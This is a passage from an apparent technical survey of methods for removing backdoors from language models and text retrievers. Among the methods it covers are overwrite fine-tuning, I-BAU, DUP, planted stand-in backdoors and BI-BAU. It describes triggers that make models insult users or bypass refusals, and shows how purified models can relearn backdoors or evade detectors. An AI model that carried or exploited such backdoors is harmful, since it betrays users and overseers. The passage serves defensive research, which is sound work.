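Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, consider two ways of removing a known backdoor from a language model. In their main tests, the phrase "Current year 2023" makes the model begin its answer with an insult. Their own method, overwrite fine-tuning, trains the model to give the correct answer y to a prompt x even when it contains the trigger δ. It lowers

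L_overwrite(θ) = −Σ log P(y | x ⊕ δ; θ)

For a retriever, the equivalent is the second term of L_fix in the previous section. The alternative is to raise the loss on the malicious response r, which makes that response less likely. This means lowering

L_raise(θ) = Σ log P(r | x ⊕ δ; θ)

Li, Chen and colleagues object to making the whole malicious response less likely, because it can also contain a good answer. If the triggered model insults the user and then correctly names Paris as the capital of France, the method also makes "Paris" less likely. They base this objection on the method's formula, and their main comparison doesn't include the method.

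Raising the loss also gives the model no indication of what it should do instead. Suppose a triggered input has three possible outputs:

| Model | Malicious output | Correct output | Another wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Repaired | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Redirected | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The repaired and redirected models both have a loss of 3.9 on the malicious output, so an objective that only raises this loss scores them equally. Overwriting instead lowers the loss on the correct output, which is 0.04 for the repaired model and 3.9 for the redirected one, so it favors the repaired model. Redirection is a particular risk in a retriever because pushing a query away from one irrelevant passage may only bring it closer to another.

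The loss on the malicious output also has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the output has a probability of 1%, and 9.2 at 0.01%. Training can therefore keep changing the model long after the malicious output has stopped appearing, which can damage the model's ordinary behaviour.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested overwriting on two language models, Llama-2 and Qwen1.5, each trained on two datasets. The attack originally succeeded almost 100% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning left the success rate at 95% to 100%, while overwriting lowered it to at most 0.02%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, changed by less than one point.

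They also dealt with the case where the defender has seen the malicious response but doesn't know the trigger. They froze the model and adjusted a few input vectors, called a parrot prompt, until the model produced that response. They then applied overwriting to the parrot prompt instead of the trigger. This is a form of trigger inversion, but easier than usual because the defender knows what output to look for. Attack success fell to at most 0.34%, and to at most 0.13% when the defender knew only the first token of the response. Overwriting with the parrot prompt did more harm than overwriting with the real trigger, lowering MMLU scores by up to 2.8 points when the defender knew the full response and by up to 4.5 points when they knew only its first token.

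A defender could try this on a targeted retriever backdoor after identifying the passage it promotes, but not on an untargeted one.

### Training against a worst-case trigger

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, developed a method called I-BAU for image classifiers, which needs neither the trigger nor its target. It looks for the one pattern δ that does the most harm when added to every clean image, and trains the model to resist it:

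min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner search raises the average loss on the correct labels yᵢ by changing δ, whose size cannot exceed C. The outer training lowers that loss by changing the model. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, which looks for a separate disturbance for each image, this method uses the same δ for all images.

One round isn't enough, because training against one pattern can make the model more vulnerable to another. Suppose only two patterns exist:

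| Stage | Loss with pattern A | Loss with pattern B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| After training on A | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After also training on B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The simplest approach alternates between finding a pattern and training on it. Zeng and colleagues ran a version of this 20 times and found it highly unstable, with attack success varying widely between runs. I-BAU also estimates how the worst pattern will shift when the model changes. If H(δ, θ) is the average loss, the gradient it uses is

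∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ

The first term is the ordinary gradient with δ held fixed. The second would be zero if the search had found a true maximum inside the size limit, because a small change in δ would then leave H unchanged. In practice the search stops early, so the second term matters.

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU against eleven attacks on two datasets. They report that it usually matched or beat the best of six other defences, ran over 13 times as fast as the quickest of them when the attack had one target, and still worked with only 100 clean images.

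*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) later reported less favourable results for I-BAU on image classifiers for four datasets. I-BAU left an average attack success of 8.3%, the lowest of the five methods tested, but clean accuracy was only 54.6%. ANP, a pruning defence, left 32.2% attack success and 76.9% clean accuracy. Arazzi and Nocera were comparing these defences with their own, and different settings might have preserved more of I-BAU's accuracy.

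I-BAU assumes that a single pattern δ of limited size activates the backdoor in any input, and that adding δ should never change the correct answer. Both assumptions hold for a sticker on a stop sign. In a retriever, a defender could add δ to the input vectors and use the contrastive loss, but the search might find a δ that has the same effect as adding a word like "France". Adding "France" to a question about rivers should change which documents come back, so training the retriever to ignore it would be a mistake. Triggers such as grammatical errors break the first assumption. Xu and colleagues did not include I-BAU in their purification tests.

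### Letting a detector choose what to unlearn

Someone running a suspect model may receive triggered inputs without knowing which ones they are. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector to find these inputs and then makes the model unlearn its response to them. The defender needs access to the model's internal layers and a small set of labelled clean examples, but not the original training data.

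The detector combines two scores, one of which is the Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far an input's internal features lie from the clean average, relative to how much clean inputs vary in that direction. For example, a distance of 3 counts as 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, and as 6 where it is 0.5. The detector calculates this distance in the three layers that best separate the clean classes.

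The other score measures how the features change from one layer to the next. It is the largest singular value of these changes divided by the sum of all the singular values. If the singular values are 6, 2 and 2, the score is 0.6, and if they are 4, 3 and 3, it is 0.4. A high score means that most of the change follows one direction, which Hu and colleagues treat as a sign of a trigger. The detector standardises both scores and takes a weighted average, with a threshold set to flag about 5% of clean inputs.

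For unlearning, DUP makes a copy of the backdoored model, called the student, and keeps the original as the teacher. It trains only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the student's frozen weights, so as to lower

−λ₁ · KL(student(x′) ‖ teacher(x′)) + λ₂ · CE(student(x), y)

KL measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ on the flagged inputs x′. Because this term has a minus sign, training pushes the student's outputs away from the teacher's. CE is the ordinary classification loss on clean examples, which preserves normal behaviour. λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

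Hu and colleagues tested DUP against four kinds of trigger. Averaged over three datasets and four language models, the detector had an AUROC of 98.13%, missed 6.3% of triggered inputs and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. These are the purification results for BERT, a small language model, used to classify text as positive or negative:

| Trigger | Attack success after DUP | Lowest attack success among three other defences | Clean accuracy after DUP |
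|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.6% | 32.5% | 89.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 0.2% | 45.9% | 90.2% |
| Biblical style | 5.8% | 45.6% | 90.1% |
| Sentence structure | 5.5% | 42.1% | 89.1% |

Attack success was at most 1.4% on Llama 3B and 0.2% on Qwen 3B. The results for style and sentence structure are especially impressive because these triggers have no fixed words to find. In BERT, unlearning removed most of the backdoor even though the detector missed 44% of the inputs triggered by sentence structure.

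Hu and colleagues also tested DUP against an attack that trains the model to represent triggered inputs much like clean ones, which should make them harder to detect. After DUP, the highest attack success rate they report is 12.3%, for the biblical style.

Without the KL term, the backdoor largely remained, as it often does after clean fine-tuning. Removing the CE term eliminated the backdoor but made the model unusable on ordinary text, as one would expect from pushing a model away from its old outputs without giving it correct ones.

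The KL term doesn't specify which passage the student should retrieve instead. In the earlier example, the repaired and redirected models both have a KL divergence of 4.3 from the original. With only two classes, such as positive and negative, a model that stops predicting the wrong class must predict the right one, but a retriever that stops returning one irrelevant passage can still return any of millions of others. A defender could avoid this by training on the correct documents instead of using the KL term, but would first have to find the correct document for every flagged question.

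DUP also depends on how many triggered inputs the defender receives. When triggers are rare, most flagged inputs will be false alarms, so most of the unlearning would push the model away from answers that were probably correct. Adapting the detector to a retriever would also require a way to choose layers without relying on classes.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

A defender who doesn't know the trigger and has no triggered inputs can create a backdoor of their own. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) train a language model to misbehave in response to a trigger they have chosen, then train it to respond correctly to the same trigger, in the hope that this second step also removes the unknown backdoor.

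They first checked whether different backdoors affect a model in similar ways. For a trigger t and layer ℓ, they average the change that the trigger causes in the model's activations:

TAC_ℓ(t) = average of [h_ℓ(x ⊕ t) − h_ℓ(x)]

They then take the cosine similarity between the average changes for two triggers.

All the backdoors in this test made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, such as a string and a writing style. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that some of this similarity may come from the similar outputs, so it doesn't prove that the backdoors share a mechanism.

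In the main removal test, the stand-in trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic". They used 200 examples to plant the backdoor and 200 to remove it, along with examples of refusals to preserve the model's safety training. The table shows how often the unknown trigger still bypassed a refusal, before and after treatment, on 99 harmful requests:

| Unknown trigger | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
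| Random string | 83.8% → 1.0% | 84.9% → 1.0% | 77.8% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% → 7.1% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 86.9% → 1.0% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% → 2.0% | 74.8% → 1.0% | 54.6% → 0% |

These are large reductions in models that someone else had backdoored. After training on refusals without a stand-in, the Llama model still had attack success rates of 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2% for the three triggers. General helpfulness, which another language model rated from 0 to 10, rose slightly for Llama but fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points for Mistral.

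The random string may have been easier to unlearn than the other triggers. Before Iwahana and colleagues planted anything, "BadMagic" already bypassed 33% of refusals in the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, compared with 5% for requests without a trigger. The model had apparently learned to respond to odd strings in general. Models whose unknown trigger was a style or sentence structure responded much less to "BadMagic", yet the treatment still worked on them.

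The main comparison doesn't show how much planting the stand-in backdoor contributes, because it has no version that skips this step and only trains the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic". The treated models also refused more harmful requests that had no trigger, so part of the improvement could come from a greater tendency to refuse. That explanation doesn't fit a second test, in which the unknown backdoor put an insult before answers to harmless questions. A stand-in with the same effect lowered attack success in Mistral from 96–100% to at most 3%.

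The stand-in has to imitate what the unknown backdoor does. Iwahana and colleagues found that a stand-in that produced insults did not reliably remove a backdoor that bypassed refusals. They therefore assume that the defender knows the attack's purpose but not its trigger. When the purpose is unknown, they suggest planting several stand-ins, which would take more computation and might make the model less useful.

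### Drawing backdoors together

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, developed a stand-in method called Locphylax that does not require knowledge of the attack's purpose. It works in two stages:

1. Plant two backdoors with different triggers and a harmless response, such as "What can I say".
2. Train the model to respond normally to both triggers.

During planting, Locphylax adds a clustering loss that penalises the distance from each triggered input's final-layer vector to both the average vector for its own trigger and the average for the other trigger. For example, if the averages are (0, 0) and (4, 0), an input at (1, 0) contributes squared distances of 1 and 9. Moving the averages closer together lowers the loss.

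Lin and colleagues found that the unknown backdoor often joined this cluster, even though the clustering loss did not include it. In one Qwen model, the unknown trigger made answers begin with "Aha". After planting, inputs with that trigger lay close to the stand-ins' inputs in the final layer. Lin and colleagues think the harmless response overwrites the malicious one, so training the model out of the harmless response corrects both.

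They also disabled attention heads, the parts of the model that control which tokens influence one another, one at a time in the layers most important to the backdoor. Before the stand-in backdoors were planted, disabling a head lowered the unknown trigger's success by 40% on average. Afterwards, the most important layer for the unknown backdoor moved from 18 to 4, the same layer as for the stand-ins, and disabling a head there lowered the trigger's success by 94%. The unknown backdoor seems to have come to depend on the same parts of the model as the planted ones. This is more direct evidence than similar activations, but it comes from one model and one unknown trigger.

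The main test covered single words, phrases and whole paragraphs as unknown triggers for a sentiment classifier. The attacks originally succeeded 88% to 100% of the time. These are the averages after treatment:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 8B | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

Fine-mixing blends the backdoored weights with those of a clean model, which the defender must have. Locphylax lowered the average attack success rate to 4.41% with almost no effect on clean accuracy. It also worked on backdoors created by editing a model's weights or manipulating its training on human preferences, leaving attack success rates between 0% and 8.25%.

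These results appear to conflict with those of Iwahana and colleagues, whose stand-in backdoors failed when their purpose differed from that of the unknown backdoor. The clustering loss may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that inserting "Aha" and saying "What can I say" are more similar behaviors than insulting someone and answering a harmful request. Neither paper tests the other's method, so it is still unclear how closely a stand-in has to match the unknown backdoor.

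### Why the removal has to carry over

All stand-in methods rely on the removal of a known backdoor carrying over to the unknown one through shared parameters or activations. A short calculation shows what this requires. Let R_s be the loss when the model should respond correctly to the stand-in trigger, and R_u the corresponding loss for the unknown trigger. The defender can calculate only R_s. A small training step of size η that lowers R_s changes R_u by approximately

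−η · |∇R_s| · |∇R_u| · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.01. If cos φ is 0.8, the step lowers R_u by 0.008. If it is 0, R_u does not change, and if it is negative, the step strengthens the unknown backdoor. Similar activations make a positive value more plausible but do not guarantee it.

The calculation also shows that once the model responds correctly to the stand-in trigger, R_s and its gradient are close to zero, so further training on the stand-in barely changes the model, even if R_u is still high. Completely removing the stand-in backdoor is therefore not evidence that the unknown one is gone.

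### The test on a retriever

Xu and colleagues adapted BPO, which Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed for supervised image tasks, and tested it on an E5 retriever with a backdoor triggered by "author". BPO plants a stand-in backdoor and then unlearns it while penalising large parameters. For the retriever, the unlearning stage minimised the sum of three terms: the ordinary contrastive loss on clean queries, the same loss on queries with the stand-in trigger paired with their correct documents, and the penalty on parameter size.

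They tried two kinds of stand-in. In the all-to-all version, each query with the stand-in trigger returned another query's document. In the all-to-one version, all such queries returned the same document. Planting took 5 epochs on 27,500 clean samples, and unlearning took 2, 5 or 10. The table gives the F1 scores for the versions in their main comparison:

| Questions and treatment | Clean F1 | Triggered F1 |
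|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before treatment | 57.04 | 28.07 |
| HotpotQA, all-to-all | 53.64 | 27.54 |
| HotpotQA, all-to-one | 55.96 | 25.99 |
| TriviaQA, before treatment | 71.15 | 48.67 |
| TriviaQA, all-to-all | 70.64 | 47.72 |
| TriviaQA, all-to-one | 70.99 | 47.97 |

Triggered F1 fell slightly in every case, so the treatment recovered none of the lost answer quality. The gap between clean and triggered F1 narrowed on HotpotQA with the all-to-all version, from 28.97 to 26.10 points, but only because clean F1 fell more. Longer unlearning brought no consistent improvement.

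For the all-to-one version, Xu and colleagues also tested the stand-in on 512 training pairs. Its chosen document ranked first for 100% of queries with the stand-in trigger after planting, and for 0% after unlearning. Planting and unlearning the stand-in had therefore both succeeded, but the original backdoor still worked, and a defender who checked only the stand-in would have missed this.

One possible reason is that retriever backdoors have less in common than the backdoors in the language-model tests. Backdoors that bypass refusals all have to switch the model from refusing to answering, whereas retriever backdoors that promote different documents have to move query embeddings towards different places. If the documents are unrelated, the movements may be too, and correcting one would not necessarily correct the other. Xu and colleagues did not compare the activation changes. Doing so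 would be a useful check before trying other stand-ins.

### Removing the wrong association

Arazzi and Nocera describe a similar problem in image classifiers, although they do not plant a backdoor. Their method, LoRAcle, tries to identify the class that an unknown backdoor targets. It trains a LoRA adapter towards each class and looks for an update that is unusually small and well aligned with the existing weights. Such an update would suggest that the model has already learned a shortcut to that class.

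LoRAcle searches for the backdoor's target class twice, once with real clean images and once with images generated from the model. The two searches agreed for about 70% of 89 backdoored models, and when they agreed, the target was correct 98% of the time. When they disagree, LoRAcle keeps a short list of classes. For each class, it tries to reconstruct a trigger and train the model to ignore it. If the reconstructed trigger covers too much of the image, LoRAcle uses clean fine-tuning instead.

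Arazzi and Nocera call a wrongly suspected class a decoy. They write that removing its association leaves the real attack intact, and that only removing the association with the true target destroys the backdoor. They use this difference to choose between the classes on the list. A decoy is a mistaken guess about the target, whereas a stand-in is a backdoor the defender has planted, so this does not directly test stand-in methods. It does show that editing one association can leave another intact. Choosing between suspects this way also requires triggered inputs, or a reconstruction good enough to replace them.

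### How far the retriever result goes

Stand-in methods may still work on retrievers, even though BPO failed on one. Xu and colleagues point out that BPO was designed for supervised image tasks, and they leave an effective adaptation for retrieval to later work. They did not run Dummy Backdoor or Locphylax in this test. Locphylax's clustering loss could be applied to query embeddings without class labels, and it might draw the unknown backdoor closer to the stand-ins than BPO did.

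The result also isn't directly comparable with the fine-tuning result in the previous section, because the two tests seem to have started from different backdoors. Xu and colleagues don't state this, but it can be inferred from their tables. BPO's starting scores on HotpotQA, 57.04 clean and 28.07 triggered, are identical to those of the targeted backdoor that promotes the passage about Pavia Cathedral. BPO's TriviaQA scores also match those of the targeted backdoor. The fine-tuning test started at 53.99 and 25.62, the scores of the untargeted backdoor.

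If this inference is right, F1 alone leaves out an important part of the BPO result. The treatment could have stopped the retriever from returning the cathedral passage and sent triggered questions to other irrelevant passages, with little effect on F1. Counting how often triggered questions still retrieved the cathedral passage would distinguish this redirection from an unchanged backdoor. A fair comparison of the treatments would apply each to the same targeted and untargeted checkpoints and report clean and triggered F1 for both, plus this count for the targeted one.

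## Why signatures can fade while the backdoor remains

Researchers who knew the trigger could easily see that BPO had failed because they could measure triggered F1. A defender who doesn't know the trigger might instead run a detector on the treated retriever. But a detector measures a signature, such as how far triggered queries lie from other queries, while the harm comes from how the retriever ranks documents. Purification changes the parameters that produce both, and it can greatly weaken the signature without correcting the ranking.

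### A smaller lead, the same winner

Take documents A and B from the first section, where only A answers the question and the clean query is (1, 0). Suppose a treatment moves the triggered query part of the way back towards the clean one:

| | Triggered query | Score of A | Score of B | B's lead | Distance from clean query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | (0.31, 0.951) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.17 |
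| After treatment | (0.568, 0.823) | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

B has lost five-sixths of its lead but still ranks first, because the top result changes only when that lead reaches zero. The signature, however, shrinks gradually as the query moves back.

This can be enough to defeat a detector. If 3% of the queries contain the trigger, the backdoor adds a variance of 0.040 in the direction of its shift before treatment and 0.025 afterwards. Suppose ordinary questions have a variance of 0.03 in some other direction. Before treatment, the backdoor's shift is the leading direction, and the spectral score separates the triggered queries. After treatment, natural variation becomes the leading direction, and the score does no better than chance, even though triggered queries still retrieve document B.

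A signature can also remain after the backdoor stops working. If the treatment moved the query slightly further, to (0.65, 0.76), A would rank first by 0.04. The query would still be 0.84 away from the clean one, so in a collection of very similar questions, a detector might flag the retriever even though it now ranks the documents correctly.

### Treating first and scanning second

Xu and colleagues found that a limited inject-and-remove treatment lowered several detectors' separation but barely improved the quality of triggered answers. The spectral score's Δ, for example, fell from 46.53 to 29.26.

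A defender who treats a retriever before scanning it would therefore be using a weaker detector on a backdoor that still works. They could not notice the drop in Δ, because calculating Δ requires knowing which questions contain the trigger. They would see only the questions and their scores, with the triggered questions standing out less than before.

A rough calculation shows how many more triggered questions the detector could miss after treatment. Suppose the scores of clean and triggered questions follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC is 50 + Δ, and the defender flags 5% of clean questions. Out of 1,000 questions, 30 of them triggered, the detector would catch about 25 triggered questions before treatment and 9 afterwards. In both cases, the defender would also have to read about 49 false alarms.

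The remaining separation, a Δ of 29.26, is far above the 4 or so expected by chance, so a scan after treatment can still find triggered questions. But a clean-looking scan is weaker evidence after treatment than before.

It makes sense to scan before treatment and keep the untreated checkpoint and the questions the detector flagged. The defender can then run those questions through the untreated and treated retrievers and compare the documents they return. If a question about football still brings up a passage about a cathedral, the treatment has failed, even if a second scan flags nothing. This checks the ranking directly, but it works only if the first scan caught some triggered questions. Xu and colleagues did not test this procedure.

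Defenders cannot always scan a model before treatment, because someone else may have treated a downloaded checkpoint before publishing it.

### When the trigger stops working

In the retriever, the signature faded but the malicious behaviour continued. Studies of image models have instead found that the malicious behaviour stops but the model keeps much of what it learned about the trigger.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured this with a "backdoor existence coefficient". They pick out the units in a backdoored network that respond most to the trigger, then compare those units' activations on triggered images across models. If S_treated is the similarity between the treated and the backdoored model, and S_clean the similarity between a clean and the backdoored model, the coefficient is the average over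 layers of

(S_treated − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean model. With S_treated at 0.8 and S_clean at 0.4, it is 0.67, so the treated model is still closer to the backdoored model than to the clean one on this scale. Only a researcher can calculate the coefficient, because it requires the trigger and a clean model.

The coefficient stayed high after treatments that had lowered attack success almost to zero. It was especially high for FST, a fine-tuning method that resets the network's final layer. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that FST mainly interrupts the path from the backdoor's features to the output. A retriever has no separate layer that picks a class, so a backdoor may not be hidden this way in a retriever. Still, the example shows how a model can stop producing the attacker's intended output while its internal features remain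 largely intact.

They then checked whether a slightly altered trigger would still work. The results are averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Before treatment, these attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time. SAU, a later method related to I-BAU, also trains on worst-case disturbances.

| Treatment | Attack success, original trigger | Attack success, altered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% |
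| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% |

Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can also fool a classifier that never had a backdoor, so these figures alone don't show that the backdoor remained. When Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same check on clean models, it succeeded 85.0% of the time in this CIFAR-10 set-up, compared with an average of 93.9% for treated models. Across four combinations of network and dataset, the averages were 61.7% for clean models and 79.3% for treated ones. The treated models were more vulnerable, by about 18 points, but most of the check's success would have occurred without a backdoor. The coefficient is better evidence that some of the backdoor remained, and it tended to be higher in the models on which the altered trigger worked best.

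The experiments also included CLIP, which is closer to a retriever than an image classifier is. CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning defence designed for such models, lowered average attack success from 92.6% to 26.8%, but with altered triggers it rose to 80.5%. The alterations are small changes to pixel values, which have no exact counterpart in a typed question, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a text retriever.

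### "Superficial safety"

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues test what they call post-purification robustness by briefly training a purified model on data that includes a very small number of poisoned examples. The paper's main strength is its comparison with clean models given the same training. If the backdoor returns quickly in the purified model but does not appear in a clean one, the purified model must have kept something that makes the backdoor easier to learn.

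The experiments covered three datasets of small images, three kinds of network and four attacks. All five practical defences tested reduced attack success to a very low level, but all five lost most of that gain in the check. FST and ANP, a pruning method, had been among the best defences, yet attack success recovered by an average of about 85% and 82% respectively. Attack success on the clean models stayed low.

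The same was true of models that had undergone "exact purification", which trains on the real triggered images with their correct labels. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, this lowered average attack success to 1.3%, and the rate rose to only 2.2% after the check. Exact purification is the classifier version of the overwriting method from the previous section, and it needs the trigger.

A second check made small changes to the triggered images without modifying the purified models, and attack success rose by 66 points on average. Min and colleagues designed these changes so that they would not also fool a clean model, which avoids much of the ambiguity in the altered-trigger results.

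The danger is most obvious when a model will be trained again. A company might purify a downloaded retriever and later fine-tune it on its users' searches, a few of which could be poisoned. An amount of poison too small to harm a clean retriever might then restore the old backdoor.

To explain why exact purification held up better, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each purified model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

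W(t) = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_purified

The blended model is the purified model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. With most treatments, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored model's share of the weights exceeded half. With exact purification, attack success was still at or below 2% at that stage and began to rise only when the share exceeded 80%. The ordinary treatments had apparently stopped as soon as the trigger failed, so a little training could undo them.

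Their remedy, path-aware minimization or PAM, tries to move the model further away. At each step it calculates the loss at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model W₀ than the current weights W are:

W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

Here ρ is the distance from W to that point. If the backdoor still works there, the loss is high and training pushes W further away, even though W already gives the right answers. PAM calculates this loss on clean images and on images containing a reconstructed trigger, so it still depends on trigger inversion.

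In the same CIFAR-10 tests, the attack success rate was 2.2% after PAM and rose to 4.6% after the check. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset, it rose from 1.6% to 7.5%, and clean accuracy had fallen from 73.1% to 68.2%.

### Forgetting as the missing condition

More recently, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain these results in terms of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old associations on which clean fine-tuning also relies. They treat the model as having learned three tasks in sequence: the ordinary task, the backdoor and the unlearning. They call unlearning complete if the final model gives the same outputs as a clean model on both clean and triggered inputs, which is much stricter than requiring the trigger to fail.

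Their derivation approximates the network as linear in its parameters. Let b be the change that the backdoor made to the parameters, u the change made by the treatment, and g(x) the gradient of the output for input x. Complete unlearning then requires

g(x) · (b + u) = 0

for clean and triggered inputs alike. If the backdoor left clean outputs alone, g(x) · b is already zero for clean inputs, so g(x) · u must be zero for them too. For triggered inputs, u has to cancel the effect of b. The treatment should therefore push directly against the backdoor while staying at right angles to the ordinary task.

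A model with two parameters shows how a treatment can fall short unnoticed. Its clean answers depend only on the first parameter, and the trigger works when the second has risen by more than 1.5. The backdoor has raised the second parameter by 3 and left the first unchanged.

| Treatment | Change that remains | Does the trigger work? | Clean answers | Rise needed to restore the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
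| (0, −3) | (0, 0) | No | Unchanged | More than 1.5 |
| (0, −2) | (0, 1) | No | Unchanged | More than 0.5 |
| (−1, −3) | (−1, 0) | No | Changed | More than 1.5 |

All three treatments reduce attack success to zero. The second leaves a third of the backdoor's change in place, so further training has to move the model only a third as far as it would a clean model for the attack to work. The same threshold effect appeared in the ranking example, but there B's lead stayed above the threshold as it shrank, so the winner didn't change. Here the remaining change is below the threshold.

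A defender doesn't know b. Zhu, Wei and colleagues show that a good substitute for a triggered image is one that the backdoored model gets wrong but a clean model would get right. Since the defender has no clean model either, their method, BI-BAU, estimates both together by alternating between two steps:

1. Alter clean images so that the original backdoored model misclassifies them, while keeping them recognisable to the model under repair and pushing their internal features in the backdoor's estimated direction.
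2. Train the model under repair to give these images their correct labels.

The second step adds two terms to the loss:

γ₁ / (1 + D_altered) + γ₂ · D_clean

D_altered and D_clean both measure how far the model has moved from its backdoored parameters. D_altered gives more weight to parameters that matter for the altered images, and D_clean to those that matter for clean ones. The first term rewards moving away from the backdoor because it shrinks as D_altered grows, falling to a fifth of its size if D_altered rises from 0 to 4. The second term penalises damage to ordinary performance, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between the two.

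An experiment with four attacks suggests that a backdoor is harder to restore when adversarial training specifically targets it. Plain adversarial training left 5.3% attack success, which rose to 65.7% after further training with a few poisoned examples. Adding only the parts of BI-BAU that target the backdoor gave 3.0% before the further training and 6.8% after it. Adding only the parts that protect clean accuracy gave 10.2% before and 74.6% after. The treatments differed little before the further training, so those results alone would not have revealed the large difference in how well the backdoor was removed.

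### Treatments that survive the check

Zhu, Wei and colleagues compared several treatments on CIFAR-10 against ten attacks, including some designed to evade defences. "Known trigger" means training on the real triggered images with correct labels. BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger and unlearns it. The BI-BAU figures are for the version that does not require knowledge of the attack's target.

| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success after treatment | Attack success after further training |
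|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | Not applicable |
| Known trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |

BI-BAU came close to the result for a known trigger but reduced clean accuracy by about six points. SAU did better than ANP immediately after treatment but much worse after further training, so the usual ranking of defences can be a poor guide to how long their effects last.

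PAM did far worse in this comparison than in the tests by Min and colleagues. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute this to attacks whose features overlap with those of the ordinary task, which make the trigger hard to reconstruct. That explains only part of the gap. Both papers tested BadNets on similar networks, but attack success after further training was 58.1% in this comparison and at most 3.9% in the earlier one. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks, which may have helped, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do the same. Zhu, Wei and colleagues were testing PAM as a rival to their own method.

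Even training on the real trigger did not guarantee a lasting repair. Two attacks accounted for nearly all of the 10.0% average. For one of them, Refool, which uses image reflections as triggers, the success rate rose from 2.6% to 70.8%. Either the training had left part of the backdoor in place, or this attack is unusually easy to relearn from scratch.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues also calculated the backdoor existence coefficient for BI-BAU and interpret its low values as a sign that the treated model resembles a clean one. They first applied a sigmoid function to the coefficient, which turns 0 into 0.5. If they otherwise kept the original scale, a clean model would score 0.5, and BI-BAU's scores of 0.01 to 0.19 would mean that its models differ from the backdoored one even more than a clean model does. That would still suggest that the backdoor's features were gone, but not that the model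 had returned to a clean state.

BI-BAU works less well when the backdoor and the ordinary task rely on the same features. Against attacks built to increase this overlap, BI-BAU kept attack success at 7.7% after further training, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points. Zhu, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that more overlap could defeat it. This could be a problem for a retriever whose trigger is an ordinary word like "author".

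The BI-BAU experiments covered only image classifiers and CLIP. In CLIP, the method repaired the image encoder and left the text encoder unchanged, whereas a text retriever would need its text encoder repaired. The CLIP result is still encouraging, since the method resisted reactivation there using a contrastive loss. After CleanCLIP, by comparison, further training brought a BadNets backdoor back to 42.7%.

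Two other defences for large models remove directions in the weights that they associate with a backdoor, but their results conflict. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested its method, OrthoPurify, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. As few as 50 poisoned examples made attack success high again after fine-pruning or CLP, another pruning method. After OrthoPurify, attack success rose substantially more slowly as the number of examples increased. The comparison includes no clean model, so it doesn't show whether the remaining rise comes from an old backdoor or a new one.

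*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) compared a purified backdoored model with clean ones, using LoRA adapters added to a language model. Its projection method lowered attack success to 0%, but one pass over a handful of poisoned examples brought it back to 100%. The same pass left the base model and a harmless adapter at 0%. Removing a direction can therefore stop a trigger completely and still leave a model that relearns the backdoor much faster than a clean model would learn it.

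Xu and colleagues' purification tests on retrievers never reached this stage because the trigger kept working throughout. If a treatment did stop the trigger, it would need the same comparison, with a treated retriever and a clean one receiving identical further training. Only researchers who planted the backdoor can run this comparison, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on how the treatment performed in such tests.

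## What a passed test can and cannot establish

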